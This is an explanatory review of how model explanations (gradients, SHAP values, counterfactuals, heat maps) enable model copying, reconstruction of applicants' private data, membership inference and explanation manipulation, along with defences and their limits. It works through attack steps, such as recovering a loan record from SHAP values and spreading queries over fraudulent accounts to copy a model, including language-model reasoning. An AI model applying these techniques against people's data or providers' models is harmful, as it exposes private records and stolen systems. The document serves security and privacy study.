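For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten, so the relative saving was smaller for more complex models. SmoothGrad's averaged gradients helped the attacker as much as raw gradients did, so smoothing heat maps to make them easier to read is unlikely to protect a model from being copied.

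These copies had the same design as the originals, and the attacker had suitable images to send. Gradients became more valuable when Milli and colleagues sent random noise instead of images. The copy of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but only 71% after 10,000 prediction queries. Gradients could be less valuable when the copy and the original had different designs. They still reduced the number of queries by a factor of ten when a VGG11 network served as the copy of a ResNet-18, but they helped very little when a ResNet-18 served as the copy of a VGG11, and Milli and colleagues do not know why.

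*MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2021) studies an attacker who has no real images. Earlier attacks of this kind use a second network to generate images, and use many of their queries to estimate the target's gradients from its predictions. A service that returns gradients as explanations makes this estimation unnecessary. In the 2024 version of the experiment, as Oksuz and colleagues report it, the existing method produced a copy with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries. With gradients, the attacker reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million queries, an eighth as many, and 92% after 20 million. However, even 2.5 million queries is more than most services would overlook.

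### Copying from counterfactuals

Aïvodji and colleagues ran the first study of copying models from counterfactuals. They targeted small neural networks trained on public records, including Adult, a 1994 U.S. census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each query, the service returned a prediction and one counterfactual.

After 1,000 queries, the copy of the Adult model agreed with the original on about 94% of test cases if the attacker had records from the same population. Agreement was still about 93% if the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own (for example, how many people there were of each age, but not how age related to education). It fell to about 85% if the attacker lacked even this knowledge and had to make up inputs at random. Knowing the design of the original network gave no clear advantage. Receiving several counterfactuals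 per query improved the copy further, but applicants also benefit from having several options, so providers face a trade-off.

Aïvodji and colleagues compared these copies with one trained on predictions alone, which used 8,059 queries, eight times as many, and reached only 81% agreement. This is weak evidence that counterfactuals help an attacker more than thousands of extra predictions, because the prediction-only copy performed poorly. Its accuracy was 76%, about what one would get by predicting that nobody in the census data earns more than $50,000. On COMPAS records, the agreement of the prediction-only copy rose from 71% to 85% when the attacker could choose the best of several network designs. A better-trained copy might also have closed much of the gap on the census data, where even the poor one was only four points below the 85% that the attacker reached with random inputs.

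There is still good reason to think counterfactuals help. If a model gives most people the same answer, an attacker who queries it with typical records gets few examples of the other answer and may train a copy that ignores them. Each counterfactual has the opposite outcome from the original query, so pairing every query with its counterfactual gives the attacker equal numbers of both outcomes. The attacker might achieve some of this balance by choosing queries more carefully, but the experiment does not show how much.

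Later work produced exact copies rather than close ones. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) proves that an attacker can use counterfactuals to obtain a functionally equivalent copy of a decision tree or a random forest (a collection of trees that vote). This works because a tree decides by comparing features with thresholds, and an exact counterfactual lies on one of those thresholds. Oksuz and colleagues report that in many tests the attack took orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier method for copying trees.

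The guarantee holds only if the service always returns the nearest counterfactual and lets the caller confine the search to any region of inputs. Many explainers only approximate the nearest counterfactual, and a lender has no obvious reason to offer such precise control over the search. The number of queries can also grow very quickly with the number of features. If each feature has three thresholds, two features give 16 cells in the input space and the attack needs at most 31 queries, but with ten features the bound is about 2.1 million. Real trees rarely use every combination of thresholds, so typical attacks should take fewer queries, and an attacker who stops early still has a usable approximation of the model.

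### How much of this is marginal leakage

Milli and colleagues come closest to measuring marginal leakage directly, because they changed only what each query returned and kept the target, the copy and the images the same. The MEGEX comparison is also fairly well controlled, since Miura and colleagues reran the earlier attack with closely matched networks and training. Oksuz and colleagues single out a third experiment, in which Yan and colleagues trained copies to reproduce heat maps as well as predictions. This raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with more categories. The gains were small on the two easier collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the predictions may have left less to learn.

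Aïvodji and colleagues changed the number of queries and the explanation at the same time, so their results are better evidence that the attack works than of how much counterfactuals contribute. The proofs about linear models and trees show that explanations can be enough to copy a model exactly, but not how much they help.

Explanations also failed to help in several experiments. In earlier work, Oksuz and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to decide which features to vary next. With 100 queries, this closely copied a logistic regression model for breast cancer data, but scores for individual pixels gave too little information to help with images. Complicated trees needed larger and more varied sets of queries. In the MEGEX experiments, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped on simpler images but were less effective on CIFAR-10, even though SmoothGrad had worked as well as raw gradients in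 Milli and colleagues' experiments. Whether processing a gradient removes the information an attacker needs seems to depend on the attack.

Withholding explanations may not remove an attacker's whole advantage. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, attackers who computed their own heat maps kept part of the benefit. Restricting explanations is therefore most justified when they are both detailed and hard to reproduce. This applies to a raw gradient from a network with thousands of inputs, especially if the service otherwise returns only a category, but not to a list of the three most important features on a loan form.

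### Adding noise and limiting queries

The simplest way to protect an explanation is to alter it slightly before release, but small changes can be almost useless. A heat map that looks different to a person can still contain the pattern needed to train a copy. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which Yan and colleagues perturbed the explanations that an attacker used for training. The copies' accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and by 0.65 points on CIFAR-10.

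Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano tried a more systematic form of noise in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024). They trained a network to generate counterfactuals and applied differential privacy to it. According to Oksuz and colleagues, ordinary counterfactuals improved the copies, while the private ones brought the copies' agreement with the original model back towards the level of an attack without counterfactuals. The private counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness to applicants.

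This result is encouraging, but it is experimental and carries no guarantee. Differential privacy protects training records, not the model itself, so an attacker can still copy a model trained with it. The protection against copying is a side effect of less precise counterfactuals, which can also harm applicants. If noise changes the refused applicant's target debt from 2.25 to 2, she pays off more than she needs to. If noise changes it to 2.4, she follows the advice, scores −0.12 and is refused again.

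Providers can leave the explanations intact and instead cap the number of requests, or watch for callers whose queries look unlike those of ordinary customers. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that monitoring would stop their attack, because it needs only a few hundred queries and no query depends on an earlier answer. The attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts under different names. If the provider allowed 100 explanations per account, copying the Adult model would take ten accounts, and the MEGEX attack that needs fewer queries would take 25,000. Limits therefore protect a large image model much better than the small models that lenders tend to use, and they do not protect a linear model that an attacker can copy from a single exact answer.

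A provider can try to deter theft with a watermark, a hidden pattern of behaviour that a copy inherits. If the thief makes the copy public, the provider can query it and look for the pattern. Aïvodji and colleagues note that this does not work against someone who uses the copy only internally, as a rival lender might.

### Faithful Defense

Rudin argued for interpretable models, but a simple model is easy to copy when its explanations are exact, which is a problem for firms. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) later proposed a partial solution in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. Their method, Faithful Defense, gives explanations that are true of the model but reveal as little of it as possible.

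Faithful Defense works on models made of rules. The model refuses an applicant if she meets all the conditions of at least one rule. If the explanation were the whole rule, an attacker would learn the outcome for everyone else it covers, so the method adds conditions that also describe the applicant. If the rule is "income below $5,000", the explanation might be "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". This explanation is true because the model refuses everyone who fits it, but it does not reveal that the model also refuses older people with the same income.

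Zhong and colleagues limit the number of extra conditions and choose them so that the explanation covers as few people in the training data as possible. Finding the best combination can be slow, but a method that adds the most useful condition at each step usually took less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the system repeats it and so discloses nothing new.

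Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, giving the attacker 2,000 queries and three strategies for choosing them. On two of the datasets, copies made using Faithful Defense explanations were generally less accurate than copies made from the full rules or from rules with randomly chosen extra conditions. Sometimes they were no more accurate than copies made without explanations, which would mean that marginal leakage was close to zero. On the third dataset, a small collection of loan applications, the advantage was less clear. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no method gives perfect protection, since an attacker with enough queries can build a copy from the decisions alone.

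The explanations were tested for truth by counting false positives, people who fit the stated conditions but whom the model would not have refused. Faithful Defense had none, while LIME's false-positive rate was between 3% and 20%, depending on the dataset. LIME protected the model slightly better in some of the longer attacks, apparently because an attacker can rely only on true explanations.

An explanation can pass the false-positive test even if it includes a condition that played no part in the decision. A 19-year-old who reads that she was refused because of her income and her age may decide to wait until she is 21, although her age made no difference. Zhong and colleagues defend the extra conditions by arguing that the lender could split its rule into one for younger people and one for older people without changing any outcome, and the explanation would then be a complete rule. This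 is logically correct, but it doesn't help her find out what to change. They would attach a notice that other reasons may exist, but she still wouldn't know that her age was irrelevant. Faithful Defense is more useful to an applicant who wants to check whether the lender used correct data than to one who wants to improve her chances.

### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A competitor can train its own model on this text, using it as a set of worked solutions, which is known as distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that one of the smaller models it had trained on solutions from its own R1 model did better at mathematics than a model of the same size that it had trained by trial and error. Anyone who obtained enough text of this kind could train a model in the same way.

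DeepSeek did not compare these models with ones trained on R1's final answers alone, so the demonstration does not show how much more the reasoning leaks than the answers do. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed extraction studies in 2026 and found little research on explanations in text, and none of the studies they reviewed used a language model's reasoning to copy it. Worked solutions plausibly teach a model more than answers do, but there are no comparisons for language models as clean as those for image models.

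Developers have restricted access to their models' reasoning anyway. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but with Claude 4 in May it began using a smaller model to summarise long passages. In February 2026 Anthropic said that competitors had collected millions of exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Aïvodji and colleagues had expected attackers to use multiple accounts to get around query limits. Summaries give competitors less to train on, but they do not prevent copying, because competitors still receive the final answers.

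A summary of the model's reasoning may omit details that could help users correct mistakes, such as the point where the model misread a programmer's file. Users also generally pay for the hidden text, which they cannot check. Even the full text may not faithfully show how the model reached its answer, but a summary written by a second model may add more errors. With Claude 4, Anthropic compromised by letting developers who need the raw reasoning ask its sales team for access. The company can then vet customers before showing them the full reasoning, while everyone else sees only the summary.

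## How explanations expose personal data

Copying a model harms the company that built it, but explanations can also expose people's personal data. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) report leaks affecting both people whose records were used to train a model and people who submit their own data to it. In the loan example, the lender derived its formula from past borrowers' records, and the refused applicant has just submitted hers. The past borrowers are at risk only if the model or the explainer retains information about them, while the applicant is at risk whenever someone else reads her explanation, because the explainer works directly from her record.

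*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* rates attacks that reconstruct data as the more serious kind, because they affect people who are using the system now. They can also be easier than attacks on training data. Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown* summarises a sceptical report on rebuilding training records. Researchers have recovered some faces and passages of text, mostly from small or overtrained models, but rebuilding a record from the finished model alone is much harder. An attacker who has the applicant's explanation, by contrast, starts with numbers the explainer calculated from the record he wants.

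### Recovering an application from its SHAP values

In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average:

sᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ).

Anyone who knows the weights and the averages can rearrange this to get xᵢ = x̄ᵢ + sᵢ / wᵢ. The stranger who received the refused applicant's SHAP report could recover her application in this way. Her income is 4 + (−0.6) / 0.6 = 3, and the SHAP values −0.8 and 0 give the rest of (3, 3, 5) just as exactly.

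A thief who doesn't know the weights or the averages can work them out from invented applications. Suppose he files two, (2, 1, 4) and (6, 4, 10), and the lender sends him the SHAP values (−1.2, 0.8, −0.2) and (1.2, −1.6, 1.0). Income rose by 4 between the two applications and its SHAP value rose by 2.4, so the weight is 0.6 and the average, where the SHAP value is zero, is 4. The same steps give him the weight and the average for debt and for years in work. In *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, a thesis summary from Meiji University in Japan, Toma proves a general version. If the model is linear and has n features, an attacker who fits a linear formula to n + 1 suitable records of his own can recover anyone else's record exactly from that person's Shapley values. This would take four applications to the lender, but two are enough if the thief also knows that each SHAP value depends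 on only one feature.

He would have learned much less from the score alone. A score of −0.6 means that 0.6 · income − 0.8 · debt + 0.2 · years employed = 0.4, and many different applications satisfy that equation. The SHAP values therefore leak much more about her than the score already does. A gradient would have revealed the lender's weights but nothing about her, because every applicant to this lender gets the same gradient. The lender's choice of explanation can thus determine whether a leaked report exposes the applicant or the lender.

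### Tests on commercial explanation services

Real models are seldom linear, and explanation services usually estimate Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested whether an attacker could still recover private inputs. They trained neural networks, random forests, boosted trees (where each tree corrects the errors of those before it) and support-vector machines on six real datasets. They explained the models with services from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and with IBM's explanation software, which they ran on their own machine. The experiments put no real customers at risk because the researchers had deployed the models themselves.

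In the stronger attack, the attacker has records similar to the victim's, as a competing bank would. The attacker sends these to the service, collects their Shapley values and trains a small neural network to reconstruct records from the values. With 100 queries, the reconstructed features were off by about 10% of their range on average. If incomes in the loan example ranged from 0 to 10, the attacker's estimate of the applicant's income would typically be off by about 1.

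The weaker attack needs no such records. The attacker sends random inputs and looks for those whose Shapley value for a feature is close to the victim's. The attacker then averages that feature's values across the matching inputs, or skips the feature if the values vary too much. With 100 queries, this attack could estimate between 28% and 95% of the features, depending on the dataset and the model, with an average error that Luo and colleagues put at about 14%. Random forests and boosted trees were harder to attack than neural networks, apparently because their decision boundaries are more jagged. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 1,600 reduced the error on one credit model by only 0.03 in the stronger attack and 0.05 in the weaker one, out of a full range of 1. A query limit would therefore have to be very strict to help.

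Luo and colleagues compared these results with random guessing. For a neural network trained on census data, the average error was 0.077 with Shapley values and 0.193 for guesses drawn from the right population. They did not compare the attack with one that uses only predictions, so the experiment shows that the attack works but not how much the explanations contribute.

The features that most affect the model's output are the easiest to recover. Luo and colleagues built artificial datasets in which some features determined the outcome and the rest were noise. The stronger attack's estimates were off by about 3% to 7% of a feature's range for the important features and about 12% to 13% for the irrelevant ones. A feature the model does not use has a Shapley value near zero whatever the applicant enters, so the value reveals nothing about her.

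Luo and colleagues also argue that some leakage is unavoidable. If Shapley values and their estimation errors both follow a normal distribution, the information that a value carries about its feature is

I(xᵢ; sᵢ) = ½ log₂(σₛ² / σ_ε²),

where σₛ² is the variance of the Shapley value from person to person and σ_ε² is the part of it that comes from estimation error. If the total variance is four times the error variance, the value carries one bit, about enough to tell whether income is above or below the median. The information falls to zero only if all the variation is error, in which case the explanation is worthless to the applicant too. The argument doesn't show that every useful explanation gives away a full record, since a fraction of a bit may be harmless. After finding an error in a proof, Luo and colleagues withdrew a theorem that had motivated the attack. They now rely on the observation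 that different inputs never produced identical Shapley values in their experiments, and the attacks and their results stand.

It is less clear how far other explanations expose the applicant. Luo and colleagues ran their stronger attack on LIME and did hardly better than guessing, with an error of 0.188. Toma found LIME about as risky as Shapley values. With 100 records to learn from, the attacker recovered 62% of features from LIME and 65% from Shapley values. With 1,600 records, the attacker recovered 83% from LIME and 77% from Shapley values. Toma counted an estimate as a success if it fell within a set margin, so these results are not directly comparable with those of Luo and colleagues. A provider should still test LIME before assuming it is safe.

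All these attacks require the victim's explanation, which the attacker must get from a leak, a theft or someone who shared it. Some reports print the person's data beside the Shapley values, so anyone who steals one can read the data without reconstructing it. Reconstruction matters when an organisation has removed the original data and therefore treats the explanation as harmless. Luo and colleagues mention companies that send explanations to outside firms for analysis and customers who post them on social media.

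### Images and hidden attributes

A saliency map for a photograph has the same layout as the photograph, so it can show an attacker where the eyes, mouth or outline of a face were. Zhao and colleagues (2021), whose work Oksuz and colleagues analyse, trained neural networks to reconstruct an image from a prediction and its saliency map. In one demonstration, the target model classified facial emotions and the attacker tried to recover the face. Reconstructions from predictions alone were poor and looked much alike for different people. Adding a saliency map improved them, and using maps for several possible classes improved them further.

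Zhao and colleagues also attacked a model that provided no explanations. They trained a stand-in model to generate heat maps from what the service returned, and this still improved the reconstruction. Withholding heat maps therefore makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

Image reconstructions are difficult to score. A similarity score may be high because the attacker has recovered the background, and low for a blurred face that the victim's friends would recognise. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend also testing whether the reconstruction identifies the person or reveals something sensitive about them.

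An attacker may want only one fact, such as an applicant's race or sex. Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained classifiers to infer such attributes from feature attributions, both when the target model used the sensitive attribute and when its developer had left it out. In both cases, across four datasets and four types of model, explanations revealed more about the attribute than predictions did. Adding the predictions to the explanations did not reliably help the attacker, and sometimes made the inferences less accurate.

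Leaving out an attribute does not protect it if other features are related to it. Suppose the lender never asks for an applicant's sex, but women in its area tend to have spent fewer years in paid work. The SHAP value for years employed then differs between women and men on average, and an attacker can learn the pattern from people whose sex he knows. This works even if the lender's formula has learned nothing about sex.

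If the applicant told only the lender about her work history, the attacker can make such a guess only because of the explanation. Anyone who already knew that history could make the guess without an explanation, so one may doubt whether it is a leak from the model. The size of the harm depends on how much the guess improves on what the attacker could already assume. If 70% of applicants are men, an attacker who always answers "man" is right 70% of the time. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to compare their results with guesses based on such proportions and with guesses from related features.

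### Three signals of membership in the training data

Membership inference threatens past borrowers. If a lender trained a model only on customers who had defaulted, anyone who learned that a person's record was in the training data would also learn that she had defaulted. *Explanations Leak* also identifies a legal risk for the provider, because the model itself may count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation if outsiders can link it to identifiable people in this way.

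An attacker who already has a person's record can exploit overfitting, the tendency of many models to fit their training records more closely than new ones. Explanations can reveal this difference in fit through their variance, through the distance to a counterfactual, or by showing the attacker which parts of the input to alter.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied the variance of explanations (how widely the numbers within one explanation are spread). If the lender converts its score into a probability of approval with the usual logistic curve, the gradient of that probability is about (0.14, −0.18, 0.05) for the refused applicant, whose score is −0.6. For an applicant with a score of 3, it is about (0.03, −0.04, 0.01), because the curve flattens away from the boundary. An overfitted model tends to place its training records farther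 from the boundary, where it is more confident, so a gradient with low variance suggests that the record was in the training data. This test would not work well on the loan model, because a formula with four numbers has little capacity to memorise individuals, and people with high scores have small gradients whether or not their records were used in training.

According to Oksuz and colleagues, an attacker in these experiments did slightly better by training a classifier on the whole explanation than by using only its variance. Integrated Gradients also leaked membership, though generally less than raw gradients did. The leakage varied with the number of features, the number of classes and the degree of overfitting, so no single figure describes the risk of releasing gradients.

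Counterfactuals measure the distance to the boundary more directly. If a record lies unusually far from its counterfactual, the model may be confident about it because it was in the training data. In 2023, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this idea with a single counterfactual for each record. Their best-known result, as Oksuz and colleagues report it, comes from HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, where the attack reached an AUC of 0.679. The AUC is the probability that the attacker ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With the threshold set so that 1% of non-members were wrongly classified as members, the attacker correctly identified 5.13% of members, about five times as many as guessing would. The attack performed close to chance with several other combinations of dataset and counterfactual method. A lender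 can therefore find out whether its counterfactuals leak membership only by testing its own system.

Liu and colleagues used explanations to guide further queries. Their attacker gradually masks the parts of an image that the explanation marks as most or least important and records how the model's confidence changes. The pattern differs between images that were in the training data (members) and those that were not (non-members). On CIFAR-100, the attack's AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931 across seven explanation methods. When only 0.1% of non-members were wrongly labelled as members, the attack found between 2.2% and 3.7% of members.

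As the earlier comparison showed, the explanations account for only part of this success. An attacker without them can disturb plain segments of the image instead, so a provider that stopped releasing explanations would remove only some of the risk. Ma and colleagues attacked models that return only a category. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacker in that study worked out the important features himself, using at most 500 queries.

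A global surrogate, a simplified model that imitates the original, can also reveal whether someone's data was used in training. Naretto and colleagues found that the surrogate sometimes revealed more than the original, depending on how closely it followed the original and how much it overfitted. A lender should therefore test a decision tree for this leakage before publishing it as a summary of its real model.

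### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, half of whom are in the training data. He determines with certainty whether 100 of them are in the data and tosses a coin for the other 9,900. His expected accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than guessing, but this low average does not protect the 100 people if membership reveals a default or a disease.

Oksuz and colleagues want researchers to report how many training-set members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 1% of non-members, or at most 0.1% if the test is large enough. They also want results broken down by type of record, since unusual and difficult records leak more. A borrower with an uncommon combination of income and debt may be easy to identify as a member even if the model protects most people well.

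Even with a low false-positive rate, most accusations can be wrong if members are rare among the people an attacker tests. At the HELOC rates, an attacker who tested 10,000 candidates, of whom only 100 were members, would correctly identify about 5 members and wrongly accuse 99 other people, so about one accusation in 20 would be right. If half the candidates were members, about 84% of accusations would be right. Some attacks avoid this problem by targeting only certain people. Ma and colleagues focused on records that looked especially vulnerable, which made their accusations more reliable but left most people out of the test.

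### Private training

The usual method of training a model with differential privacy, DP-SGD, changes each step of training. It cuts the gradient from every record down to a maximum size, so that no record can have much influence, and then adds random noise. The result satisfies

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of results S. M is the training procedure, δ is a very small number, and ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

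The definition limits how well an attacker can infer membership. If S contains every result that would lead the attacker to say "member", the left side is the attacker's true-positive rate and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the attacker can find at most 2.7% of members if ε is 1, and at most about 20% if ε is 3. If ε is 5, the formula gives 148%, which is no limit. An ε below about 1.6 would rule out the 5.13% that Pawelczyk and colleagues achieved on HELOC, provided the guarantee covered the counterfactuals as well as the model.

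Whether the privacy guarantee still holds when explanations are released depends on how the explainer works. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Patel and colleagues showed that an explanation computed only from a privately trained model cannot weaken the guarantee, however detailed it is. Many explainers also use reference data, the R in e(x) = φ(f, x; R). If the lender trains its formula privately but computes SHAP values from real customers' records, those records have no protection when used as reference data.

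*Explanations Leak*, by Ezzeddine and colleagues, tested how counterfactuals affect private training. The attacker trained "shadow models", imitations of the real model whose training data he knew, and used them to teach a classifier to recognise members of the real model's training data. In the version with counterfactuals, he also collected an explanation for each query. The table gives the results for one of the two datasets, which contained 14,980 brain-signal readings from which the model predicted whether a person's eyes were open.

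| Privacy budget ε | Accuracy of the model | Attack accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| No private training | 96% | 58% | 77% |

Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals greatly weaken the protection of private training. This may well be true of their own system. They trained the counterfactual explainer on the same dataset as the model but used private training only for the model, so the formal guarantee did not cover the explanations.

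The figures are weaker evidence than they look. An attacker who is right 26% of the time on a yes-or-no question could reverse every answer and be right 74% of the time, so an accuracy this low does not prove privacy. With private training, 67% to 69% of the attacker's "yes" answers were correct, with or without counterfactuals. The counterfactuals may therefore have led the attacker to answer "yes" more often without making those answers more reliable. Ezzeddine and colleagues do not report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which would settle the matter. The attack also did better at ε = 3 than at ε = 10, although ε = 3 is the stronger privacy setting and should have made the attack less successful.

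The proposed defence combines private training with active learning, in which the developer trains on a small set of records and repeatedly adds those the model is least sure about. Records that the developer never uses cannot be members of the training set. When a model predicted which building a person was in from Wi-Fi signals, active learning needed only 10% of the available records to match the full model's accuracy. On the brain signals, it used 77%. Adding private training usually increased the number of records needed.

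Active learning protects people whose records it leaves out of training, but it may do little for those whose records it selects, because the most informative records can be the unusual ones that leak most. In one combined setting with ε = 3 on the brain signals, the share of all records that stayed hidden fell from 66% to 36% when the attacker had counterfactuals. Among the records used for training, it fell from 54% to 14%. Reporting only the figures for the whole dataset would therefore understate the risk to people whose records were used for training.

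Private training can also make a model's predictions and explanations less useful. The accuracy of the model that predicted buildings fell from 100% to 40% at ε = 1 and to 86% at ε = 10. The counterfactuals for the brain signals stayed about as close to the original inputs as before, but Ezzeddine and colleagues did not ask people whether they were still useful. Liu and colleagues found that practical settings of DP-SGD could badly damage both predictions and explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that moving the decision boundary can make the advice in a counterfactual harder to follow.

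### Protecting the explanation itself

Protecting one of a model's outputs does little to protect another. MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidence scores to make it harder for an attacker to infer which records were in the training data, but it does not change feature attributions. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues attacked models protected by MemGuard and still reached AUCs between 0.872 and 0.885. A provider that returns both scores and explanations has to test them together, because an attacker can use both.

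DeepLeak, a study by Benhmida and colleagues, covers 15 explanation methods and tests three ways of changing an explanation before release: clipping (cutting extreme values down to a limit), masking (removing some values) and adding noise. According to Oksuz and colleagues, these measures reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. DeepLeak also found that the number of features in an explanation and its sensitivity to small changes in the input predict leakage better than the choice of method does. A developer can measure both before choosing an explanation method.

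This is the most encouraging result for protecting past borrowers, but it comes with no guarantee. The tests used images and covered only membership, so they do not show that a masked SHAP report would protect the applicant. The 3.3% loss is an average, so a few people's explanations could have become useless. Oksuz and colleagues note that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who does not adapt. If the noise changes each time, an adaptive attacker can request explanations for the same record repeatedly and average it away.

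Patel and colleagues' method, DPGD-Explain, formally guarantees that no record in the reference data has much effect on an explanation. It fits a simple linear model near the input, much as LIME does, and adds noise at each step of the fitting. The guarantee does not cover the person whose case is explained. Toma and Kikuchi (2024), in *差分プライバシーを保証したモデル説明DPGD-Explainに対するレコード再構築リスクの実験評価*, tested whether the noise also protects that person. On the census records, the attacker recovered less than without noise, but still beat random guessing at every privacy budget.

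Toma and Kikuchi also judged the private explanations inadequate at every privacy budget up to 10. For a scathing film review, the explanation without noise correctly marked "awful" and "worst" as negative, but the one with ε = 10 did not. On the reviews, the attacker's success rate rose when they added noise, probably as an artifact of how they measured success. They recorded which of 500 common words each review contained, and most reviews contain few of them, so an attacker who mostly answers "absent" is usually right. The AUC gave a more believable result, falling from 0.72 without noise to 0.57 with it in the example they plotted.

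The applicant's own data is harder to protect than the training set, because private training does not cover the record being explained. Dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting, made the attacks by Luo and colleagues more accurate because it smooths the decision boundary, which makes it easier to learn how to reconstruct the input from the explanation.

Rounding the Shapley values is not much better. Luo and colleagues reduced each value to one of 5, 10 or 20 levels, which weakened the attack with random inputs but hardly affected the one with similar records. Even with 5 levels, a form with 14 features allows about 6.1 billion different reports, so most people's reports are still unique. Releasing only the values for the most important features protects the rest of the form. But the features whose values are released are as exposed as before, and they probably include some that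 the applicant most wants to keep private, such as her debt.

Luo and colleagues argue that differential privacy cannot solve this problem. To hide which applicant an explanation describes, the lender would have to give any two applicants nearly the same explanation. Someone refused because of her debts would then get much the same reasons as someone refused because of a low income. A lender could instead hide only small differences, such as between incomes of 3 and 3.2. But Oksuz and colleagues still list the right definition of privacy for the explained record as an open problem.

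In *Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features*, Meel, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) study how an applicant rejected by a model could privately retrieve the closest accepted record from a database, with the features she cannot change held fixed. A lender could use such a scheme to offer her a counterfactual without linking it to her query. But the closest accepted record may belong to a real customer, in which case the lender would disclose that customer's data to explain the applicant's rejection.

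## Whether attackers can alter an explanation

Some attackers copy a model or reconstruct a record without changing the explanations, while others aim to change them. Suppose the provider is honest and someone else interferes. In the basic case, as with the altered CT scan, a slight change from x to x′ makes e(x′) very different from e(x) but barely changes the prediction, so the attack can't be detected from the prediction alone.

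*Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) describes a motive for altering an explanation. A criminal may be unable to stop a detector from flagging his fraudulent website, but an analyst may read the explanation before she has the site taken down. If the reasons look absurd, she may dismiss a correct alert as a false alarm.

The loan formula resists this kind of attack. Its gradient is (0.6, −0.8, 0.2) for every applicant, so no change to an application can alter it. The SHAP values shift, but only in proportion to the change in the input. Adding 0.1 to an applicant's debt lowers the SHAP value for debt by 0.08. To distort the explanation more, the attacker needs a model whose gradient varies from one input to another.

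### Why a small change can be enough

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with two tests and scores each applicant on the weaker result:

score = min(income − 4, 2 − debt).

An applicant with an income of 2.99 and a debt of 3.00 scores −1.01. Income is her weaker test, so the gradient is (1, 0) and only income appears to matter. An applicant with an income of 3.00 and a debt of 3.01 also scores −1.01, but his gradient is (0, −1), so only debt appears to matter. The two applications are nearly identical and get the same score, but each score is explained by a different feature.

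On a graph of income against debt, the applicants who score −1.01 form a line with a right-angled corner. The gradient is always perpendicular to this line, so it turns 90 degrees at the corner. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) traces the weakness of neural networks to the same geometry. The inputs that produce a given output form a surface, and hidden units that switch abruptly between zero and a positive value put kinks in it.

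Dombrowski and colleagues rounded off the kinks by replacing each abrupt switch with a smooth curve called softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), where z is the unit's weighted sum. A large β keeps the curve close to the original kink and a small β flattens it. They then proved that for two nearby inputs p and q with the same output,

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q),

where h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that area, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore limits how far the explanation can change. The distance along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between two points, which is another reason why two images that look the same can have different explanations.

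The provider can use this result without changing any predictions by computing only the explanations from a smoothed copy of the network. In the two-test model with β = 1, both applicants would get a gradient of about (0.50, −0.50). This gradient describes a slightly different model from the one that made the decision, because a tiny change in the first applicant's debt would not affect her real score. It may still be better advice, since raising her income alone would help only until debt became the weaker test.

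### Changing the input

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the attack on photographs. They adjusted the pixels of a photograph, such as one of a dog, until its explanation, a heat map, resembled one they had chosen, such as the heat map for a photograph of a cat, while the network's output stayed nearly constant. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The heat maps closely matched their targets, the changes to the photographs were hard to see, and every image kept its classification. Results were comparable on three other networks.

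This attacker can choose what the false explanation looks like but needs a copy of the model to compute the adjustments. Earlier that year, Ghorbani and colleagues had shown that small changes to an image could change its explanation, though without steering it towards a chosen target.

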